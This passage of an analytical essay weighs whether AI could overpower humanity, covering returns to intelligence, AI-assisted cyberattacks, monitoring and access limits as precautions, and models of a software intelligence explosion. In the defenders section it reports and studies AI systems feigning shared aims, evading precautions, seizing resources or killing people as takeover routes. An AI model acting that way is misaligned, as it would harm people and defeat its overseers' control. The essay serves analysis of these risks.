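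The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Hanania quotes in reply, argues that thinking faster wouldn't help an Einstein much with a search that grows exponentially. If each extra element in a theory doubles the number of possible theories, thinking a thousand times faster is enough for only about ten more elements (2^10 = 1,024). Pinker adds that experiments would still take time. If a project needs a year of thought and a year of experiments, thinking a thousand times faster shortens it from two years to just over one.

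Pinker is right that making a scientist a thousand times faster doesn't produce a thousand times as much science. But his first point is about blind search, and he accepts that good scientists look only where the truth is likely to be. His second point applies less to work that needs few slow experiments, such as programming. Speed and copying could therefore give a large advantage in some fields and a modest one in others.

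### Problems that are too easy or too hard

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Hanania suggests that extra intelligence stops helping when a problem is too easy or too hard. Once someone understands that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer adds nothing. On a hard problem, such as bringing democracy to China, someone with an IQ of 120 would probably have more sensible ideas than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would improve on them. He suspects that most problems are of one kind or the other, and that we overestimate how much intelligence helps because we pay attention to the few problems that some people can solve and others can't. He describes his confidence in all this as "pretty low".

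Even if Hanania is right about most problems, AI could still gain decisive power if there is at least one route to it on which every problem is hard for people but solvable for AI.

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, gives a more general reason to expect a limit. Noah Smith, an economics writer, quotes him in Asia Times comparing gains in intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than "making the tower taller". A ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are close to the limit at many real tasks because the outcomes contain "irreducible error", unpredictability that no forecaster can remove. For example, even the best gambler can't predict a fair die more than one time in six on average. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially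 teams.

They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, and point out that being smarter than a dog is little help in getting it to give up its bone. But fraudsters do persuade some people to hand over their savings, and an AI that could talk to millions of people at once would need to persuade only a few of them, provided they were the right ones.

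Barak and Edelman's main argument is that intelligence gives less advantage the further ahead one plans. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones for days or weeks ahead, but not further into the future. Barak and Edelman expect the same of business and politics, so they think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. Their evidence comes from cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with about 0.7 for future members of parliament and about 0.85 for future heads of companies with at least 250 employees. If leadership depended mainly on these skills, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

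The Swedish figures are also compatible with the opposite view. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so scores rise with the size of the company, as they would if the skill were useful. Companies also look for experience, contacts and charm, and hardly anyone is in the top 0.1% for everything. Differences between people may also be a poor guide to how machines would compare with people, just as the small gap between the world's two fastest sprinters is a poor guide to how much faster a motorcycle is.

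### When a small edge decides a contest

People can agree about how accuracy improves and still disagree about whether the returns are diminishing. Suppose that each doubling of effort halves an agent's remaining prediction error, and that the agent starts with an error of 20%:

| Effort | Accuracy | Gain from the last doubling | Chance of 50 correct predictions in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
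| 1 | 80% | | 0.001% |
| 2 | 90% | 10 points | 0.5% |
| 4 | 95% | 5 points | 8% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 28% |
| 16 | 98.75% | 1.25 points | 53% |

Accuracy shows quickly diminishing returns. The last doubling of effort takes eight times as much extra effort as the first and adds an eighth as much accuracy. It's hardly worthwhile for someone who has to answer a single question. But if a plan has fifty steps and fails at the first wrong prediction, the last doubling is the most valuable one in the table.

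Now suppose that two opponents each make one prediction per round, and that the first to be wrong when the other is right loses. If the human's error is h and the AI's is a, the odds in the AI's favour are:

h(1 − a) / a(1 − h)

Suppose a human is 97.5% accurate, and an AI that puts in sixteen times as much effort is 99.84% accurate. The AI is only 2.34 percentage points more accurate, but it wins about 94% of such contests.

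The AI wins less often if some of the error is irreducible. Suppose that bad luck adds 2 percentage points to each side's error rate in every round, independently of the other side. The AI then wins 68% of the time. If bad luck adds 20 points, the AI wins 53% of the time. The AI's skill is the same in all three cases. Whether intelligence decides a contest therefore depends more on how much of the outcome is luck, and on whether one mistake is enough to lose, than on whether returns to intelligence diminish.

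Luck probably matters much less in breaking into a computer than in winning an election. An attacker can also often try again after a failure, and then the column for fifty correct predictions in a row overstates how hard the task is.

### Getting round the other limits

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei takes this example from economics, where the value of a bit more of one thing depends on how much there is of the others. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system:

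- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even an extremely powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
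- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, for example through the requirements for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many transistors.

Amodei thinks that these limits will hold AI back a great deal at first and less as time goes on, because an intelligent system can design a better particle accelerator or find a way to replace animal experiments with experiments on cells. He thinks more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that some discoveries came late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general.

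Examples like CRISPR are less convincing than they seem, because we hear about the neglected ideas that worked. Nobody has counted the ones that would have failed, so it's hard to tell how much a cleverer biologist would have gained by pursuing every neglected idea.

Amodei's list covers limits on how fast AI could do good, and an AI that didn't mind doing harm would face fewer of them. He says that respect for laws and for people's safety would constrain only an aligned AI, meaning one that shares human aims. For example, the need for clinical trials would slow down a system trying to cure cancer but not one trying to hurt people. *The Adolescence of Technology* reuses his definition of powerful AI to describe the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns". So someone can consistently believe that returns to intelligence are limited and that very intelligent systems are dangerous.

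Readers corrected Hanania's essay in a similar way. He had imagined an AI that takes over California, then the federal government, then the world, and argued that nobody can model society well enough to plan this, because complexity grows faster than the number of people. Three people at a party form 3 pairs, for example, and six people form 15. Readers replied that killing people is easier than controlling them and doesn't require a model of society. One pointed out that people drive from Los Angeles to New York without predicting what every other driver will do. Hanania accepted that complexity theory now seemed the wrong way to think about the problem.

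But killing people also takes more than intelligence. A weapon that works in theory may fail in practice, so an attacker has to test it, and testing takes equipment and time. An AI system that killed the people who run power stations would need machines to do their jobs. Hanania thinks these obstacles would at least delay a disaster and give people more time to work on safety.

Some of the knowledge that an AI system would need isn't written down. Smith's example is Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the machines that produce advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that not even the people at Zeiss know how the company does it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. An AI system that stole all of the company's documents still couldn't make the mirrors.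 Smith expects AI to learn this kind of skill eventually by analysing data from cameras and sensors in factories. It would need the factory owners' help to do this.

### Whether defenders keep up

Barak and Edelman imagine a conflict with a hostile AI in which the humans also have AI. They compare two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other with AI in every job. If AI is mainly better at short tasks that people can check, such as writing software, both companies get nearly all of the benefit. In the prediction contest, this would be like giving the human the same sixteenfold increase in effort, which would make the odds even again.

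That only works if the defenders can trust their own AI. A security team that relies on AI to check millions of lines of code can't repeat all the checking by hand. If AI systems can pretend to share their users' aims, as Grace warns, some of the defenders' tools might work against them. Barak and Edelman expect systems that learn from short tasks not to develop long-term goals, and they point out that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Both may be true, but they are premises about how AI systems behave, and showing that defenders have equally capable AI doesn't establish either.

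Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power. For example, a brilliant accountant can't empty a company's bank account if every large payment needs a second signature. They favour similar precautions for AI, including audits, monitoring, and giving each system access only to what it needs. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, agrees that the central disagreement is whether greater capability brings power more or less automatically or whether power depends on institutions and incentives. But Kalish also expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to help AI overcome some of the obstacles to its use more quickly. A company that gives its AI system more access may get more work out of it, so competition could weaken the precautions before anyone attacks them.

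Milton Mueller, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, objects to the idea that superior intelligence would make a machine all-powerful. His objection succeeds against anyone who thinks intelligence has no limits. But the argument for catastrophe assumes only that AI would have enough power to defeat humanity, just as an army can conquer its neighbour without being able to conquer every country on Earth. To refute that assumption, a critic has to show that AI would have less power than this.

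### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

Computer security is a good place to test whether defenders keep up, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software first. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a clear improvement on earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

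Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It treats finding a software flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index that mainly measures exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

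The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. According to the security startup AISLE, even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs, had reportedly already used several other AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the main practical gains in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

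The curl result is encouraging for defenders. If software contains a limited number of flaws and defenders find them first, a better model has few left to find. This is Hanania's "too easy" problem, here favouring humanity. But most software gets much less attention than curl, and someone has to install each fix. Epoch AI expects that if models like this became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Attackers can work as fast as their AI system allows, while a hospital may have to wait for a quiet weekend to update its computers.

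None of this shows what happens when a strong attacker meets a strong defender. Tom Quinn reported on the technology site Digit that the AI Security Institute couldn't tell from its tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Breaking into computers is also only part of taking control, because a country can lose its computer networks for a week and still have its army, farms and government.

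### Fast and slow domains

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI surpassing people. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help understand the solution. Almost none of Amodei's limits apply to mathematics, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof.

AI has also done very well at diagnosing simulated patients. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical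 emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Both gaps suggest that generalist physicians are not near the limit of what is possible in diagnosis. However, real patients may forget to mention a symptom or refuse a blood test, which the simulated patients don't do, and curing a patient takes more than a correct diagnosis.

Change has been slower in hospitals themselves. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Smith notes that the United States has slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade ago, and that productivity growth has been fairly good but not remarkable.

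This contrast has two possible explanations. If intelligence adds little to such work, better models won't change it much. If regulations, habits and old equipment are causing the delay, the changes may arrive later. Employment figures don't show which explanation is right, and a hospital that reads scans more cheaply may order more of them and need more radiologists. The figures also come from organisations that choose whether to adopt AI, so they are weak evidence about a system that takes resources without permission, except where the delay has physical causes.

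Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if Chollet is right that it will never become much more intelligent than the best people. Companies can build more data centres and robots whenever they have the money, while the number of human workers depends on the birth rate. If so, someone could be wrong about the returns to better thinking and still be right that AI systems will become very powerful, because there will be so many of them.

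### What would count as evidence

Nobody can safely test the whole premise, but each of its three claims makes predictions that people can check:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns don't flatten near the human level | AI beats the best human teams at forecasting elections or running businesses for several years, and newer models win by more | Models keep improving at mathematics, but the best ones remain level with human teams at these tasks |
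| AI can get round other limits | Research projects led by AI finish several times faster than similar projects led by people, including the time for experiments | AI does the thinking in minutes, but the projects take almost as long as before |
| Defenders gain less than attackers | Break-ins at well-defended organisations become more common although both sides have equally good AI | Such break-ins become rarer as both sides' AI improves |

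The comparisons have to be fair. Beating people who have no AI tools shows that an AI system is better than they are at the task, but not that it would defeat opponents who have such tools. Spending also affects the results, as the flaws found with Mythos Preview show. To learn whether a new model is better at finding such flaws, researchers could give it and an older model the same budget and code.

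The results may also differ by domain. If AI turned out to be no better than people at forecasting elections, that would be evidence against a takeover through politics, but only weak evidence about one through cyberattacks. Defenders might keep up in computer security but fall behind in biology, because developers can patch software overnight, while a new vaccine needs months of trials and manufacturing.

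## Whether AI research can feed its own acceleration

A better AI system can do part of the work of building its successor, which gives AI research a feedback loop that most research, such as the search for new cancer drugs, lacks. But each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas, which makes the next one harder to find. The argument from rapid progress depends on the premise that each gain in AI speeds up the next by more than the added difficulty slows it down.

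Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, and a software improvement lets them do twice as much work on the same chips. If the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, they will finish it in three-quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much work, they will need one and a half times as long. Improvements get harder in both cases, so showing that they get harder doesn't settle whether progress will speed up or slow down.

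### From Jones's equation to r

The economist Charles Jones developed an equation for how research produces progress. Applied to AI, it is:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given computer can do. The left side is A's proportional growth rate, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Twice as many researchers rarely make progress twice as fast, because some of them try the same ideas. A λ of 1 means there is no duplication, while at 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress.

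The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the work gets harder. If β is 0, a 10% improvement takes the same amount of research however efficient the software already is. If β is 1 and there is no duplication, that improvement takes twice as much research each time efficiency doubles.

Four steps lead from this equation to the condition for acceleration:

1. Multiply both sides by A, which gives dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β).
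2. Let AI systems do all the research. Labour is then computing power times efficiency, or L = K × A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
3. Put this into the equation, which gives dA/dt = c × K^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β).
4. Hold computing power fixed, as the definition of a software intelligence explosion requires, and combine the constants into k.

The result is:

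dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

If p is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. If p is above 1, the growth rate itself rises as the software improves, and if p is below 1, it falls. Since p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, the condition is the same as:

r = λ/β > 1

This ratio, r, is the returns to research. When there is no duplication, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the example above, r is about 1.7 if the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work, and about 0.6 if it takes three times as much.

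### Ten doublings

Suppose there is no duplication (λ = 1) and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce is twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Research needed, compared with the doubling before | Time needed, compared with the doubling before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
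| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 4 months | 75 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 57 months | 295 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take a little over six years if r is 1.2 and nearly 25 years if r is 0.8. Early on, the two cases would be hard to tell apart, because the second doubling takes about 11 months in the first case and 14 in the second. If r is 1.2 but duplication lowers λ to 0.5, the ten doublings take 94 months instead of 75.

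Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that AI able to do all AI research would at first speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. At the median, a first doubling that would have taken a year would take a month and a half, and ten doublings would take about three years even if r were 0.8. So r determines whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, but the size of the jump needs a separate estimate.

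### Thorstad's case against the growth premise

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that nobody has given sufficient reason to expect a long period of accelerating growth. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to keep this up grew eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researchers, so it will remain when AI systems do the research.

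Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both replies seem right, so the example gives the thesis little support.

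To get faster-than-exponential growth, Bostrom assumes that adding one more unit of intelligence gets easier in proportion to the intelligence a system already has. In Jones's equation, this means that β is 0, so a 10% improvement never gets harder. Bostrom's evidence is that computer chips kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort grew eighteen-fold.

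This is a good objection to Bostrom's assumption, but without duplication, an explosion only requires β to be below 1, not equal to 0. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, which is about four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which puts r at about 5 and β at about 0.2. So even in the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, returns were far above the level an explosion needs.

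This doesn't show that better chips could have set off an explosion by themselves, since people design chips and new chips need new factories. AI software may also have very different returns. And high returns in the past don't guarantee high returns in the future. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that most forecasters expect the doubling to end this decade or think it already has. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. An argument that uses r to predict ten more doublings has the unstated premise that r will stay about the same throughout.

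Thorstad's other main objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure performance, as Ord's chess example shows. Estimates of r avoid this problem by measuring efficiency. But Thorstad could accept that software efficiency will grow a thousandfold and still deny that the resulting systems would be vastly more intelligent.

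### Replies from evolution and from software

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses evolution as evidence of what happens when brains themselves improve. The history of science shows only what happens when human brains, which have hardly changed, work on harder and harder problems. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains does not seem to have become drastically harder along the way.

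The evidence is relevant to β but doesn't narrow down its value much. Early humans didn't design their descendants' brains, and nobody knows whether the pressure to become more intelligent stayed the same for millions of years. Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers's example also applies here, because the record stops at the human level and doesn't show how the curve continues beyond it.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system at a given level of performance halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. This would put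 r above 1, so AI that could do all AI research would probably set off a software intelligence explosion.

The conclusion depends on how researchers are counted. If efficiency doubles every 15 months and the number of researchers doubles every 24 months, r is 1.6. If the number of researchers doubles every 12 months instead, r is 0.8. It's unclear whether the count should include a physicist who has just switched to machine learning or an engineer who keeps the computers running.

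Measures of efficiency may also miss some progress, which would make r look too low. Eth and Davidson point out that ChatGPT was much better at conversation than the model it was based on, but that nobody knows how to express this as a gain in efficiency. Growth in computing power could instead make r look too high. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, so researchers have had more of it for their experiments. If that is partly why software improved, the researchers' own work contributed less than it seems, and progress would be slower once computing power stopped growing.

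An earlier analysis by Erdil and colleagues (2024) also found that r might be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by field. The published estimates therefore make an r above 1 plausible without ruling out 0.8, and the value of r matters most in that range.

### A test that stops at 100%

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing spending on AI with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly improvement in scores fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns.

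But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 90% can't gain another 16.1 points, however much it improves. Gains on such a test have to shrink as scores approach the maximum, whether AI progress is slowing, steady or accelerating. Detecting diminishing returns requires a measure on which scores can still rise.

Efficiency is such a measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two-thirds each year. If that held from 2020 to 2025, efficiency doubled about eight times while spending doubled about 2.3 times, which would put r at about 3.5. This figure is too crude to rely on, because spending by a whole industry is a poor measure of research effort, but it uses the same spending figures as El Louadi and leads to the opposite conclusion.

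El Louadi also argues that if an intelligence explosion were under way, each improvement would take less effort than the last. The table of ten doublings shows that this is wrong. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but progress still accelerates because the AI workforce doubles each time.

A stronger point in the paper is that, by November 2025, no AI system had kept improving itself without human help, and people had conceived every major new design. This is evidence of how much research AI was doing at the time, but only weak evidence of what the returns would be if AI did all of it.

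### Whether experiments hold research back

The derivation of r assumed that research needs only labour. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and the amount of computing power is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Extra researchers may therefore be of little use.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition changes. It depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In the notation used here, their results are:

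| How labour and computing power combine | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Labour can readily replace computing power (σ above 1) | r is above 1 |
| Labour can partly replace it (σ equal to 1) | r is above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| Research needs both (σ below 1) | β is below 0, so improvements get easier as software gets better |

The middle row can raise the required r a lot. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the weight of computing power is 0.45. r would then have to be above about 1.8, so an r of 1.2 would no longer be enough. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because if improvements got easier, even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

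To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. People do this when goods can replace each other, as when a family buys more chicken because beef has become expensive. This version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace computing power.

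But leading models also grew much larger over those years. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, the price of one experiment rose faster than pay did. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. On this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

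The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They say this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

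Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get around the shortage, because better software has made experiments more efficient in the past. This helps if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow with the latest model, better software doesn't let a company run more of them, because it improves the model and the experiments in the same proportion. Learning from small experiments doesn't sustain acceleration either if that ability stays fixed. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many tests, but that number still doesn't grow. For research to keep accelerating in the second version of the model, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at predicting large results from small tests. Developers could measure this by having successive models predict the outcome of a large training run from experiments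 of a fixed size.

Other bottlenecks may matter too, and Thorstad points out that a single one is enough to slow growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power for training, and data among the inputs that could run short. Human labour is a bottleneck if AI can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models separately how better AI adds research labour and how it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

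### What METR found at Anthropic

By 2026 people could look for the feedback loop directly. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

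The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this estimate. On an index combining many tests, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI systems still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

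METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the dispute about experiments, but Anthropic's removals included the analysis of bottlenecks.

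If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much:

1. Capabilities depend on software and on training computing. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Software progress depends on labour and on experiments. If both matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
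3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic employees informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. But the second step assumes that the computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would also give them much more computing power. In Tadepalli's model, four times as much labour makes software progress only about 2.1 times as fast, while four times as much labour and computing power makes it four times as fast. Once Tadepalli takes the extra computing power into account, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to below 50%. A software intelligence explosion would happen without extra computing power.

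A rival explanation gives AI assistance little part in the speedup. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale training to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was late to benefit from the same method. A new training method would produce one change of pace followed by steady progress, while a strengthening feedback loop should make progress speed up repeatedly. One year of data is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

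A small experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because the assignment was random and the task was the same, differences in company budgets can't explain the result. But this was a pilot with a single task, and making a script faster is the kind of well-specified work that AI does best.

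These findings support half of the premise, that better AI speeds up AI research. They don't show that this help grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements. Even if r were 0.8, AI assistance could double the pace of research once, and progress would then gradually slow. Anthropic's computing power was also growing during the period, whereas r describes what happens when computing power is fixed. More direct evidence would come from tracking how much research, by people and AI systems combined, each successive doubling of efficiency takes, with the effect of extra computing power separated out.

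### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it might meet the threshold imminently, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

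Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Including expected progress makes sense in a safety policy, because a company that waits until it observes a dangerous acceleration may have little time to prepare. But it makes the announcement weaker evidence about the feedback loop. The statement "Anthropic has met its threshold for dramatic acceleration" is partly a forecast, though it sounds like a fact about what AI has already done. Someone who cites it as proof that AI research is already accelerating itself relies on the unstated premise that Anthropic's forecast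 is correct.

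## How fast and how far capability would rise

AI research could accelerate itself and still take decades to produce a system that can overpower humanity, or level off before it produces one. An argument for a sudden takeover therefore also has to assume that each cycle of AI systems building better AI systems becomes very short, and that the ceiling on capability is far above the human level. Both premises came up in the reconstruction of Good's passage.

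The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p contains two premises that are easy to overlook. It has no term for delay, so every improvement in the model immediately helps produce the next one. It also sets no upper limit on A, because diminishing returns can slow A's growth but never stop it. Someone who accepts the equation because the value of p seems right has accepted both premises without evidence for either.

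### Growth that runs to infinity

When p is above 1, A becomes infinite on a particular date. In the earlier example, with r at 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months and each later one took 0.89 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 110 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The equation must stop describing real AI systems by that date.

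Ord's August 2026 paper shows that growth can be faster than exponential without running to infinity. One example is:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Here A squares itself at equal intervals, for instance from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. It eventually overtakes every exponential, but it's finite on every date. For any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) stays positive, the test is whether the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is finite:

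t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity in a finite time if its rate of increase is proportional to any power of A above 1, but not if the rate is proportional to A log A, although that growth is also faster than exponential. The A log A case could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the number rises, because they learn from one another's work. Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations produces this kind of growth. But the usual equation leaves that range out, so its users can't distinguish growth that is faster than exponential from growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

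### Generation time

AI development happens in rounds. A company trains a model, the model helps to build its successor, and the improvement contributes to further progress only once the successor is ready. If the length of a round, called the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however quickly the gains grow.

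Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain from it, capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if:

Σ Tₙ is finite, and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite

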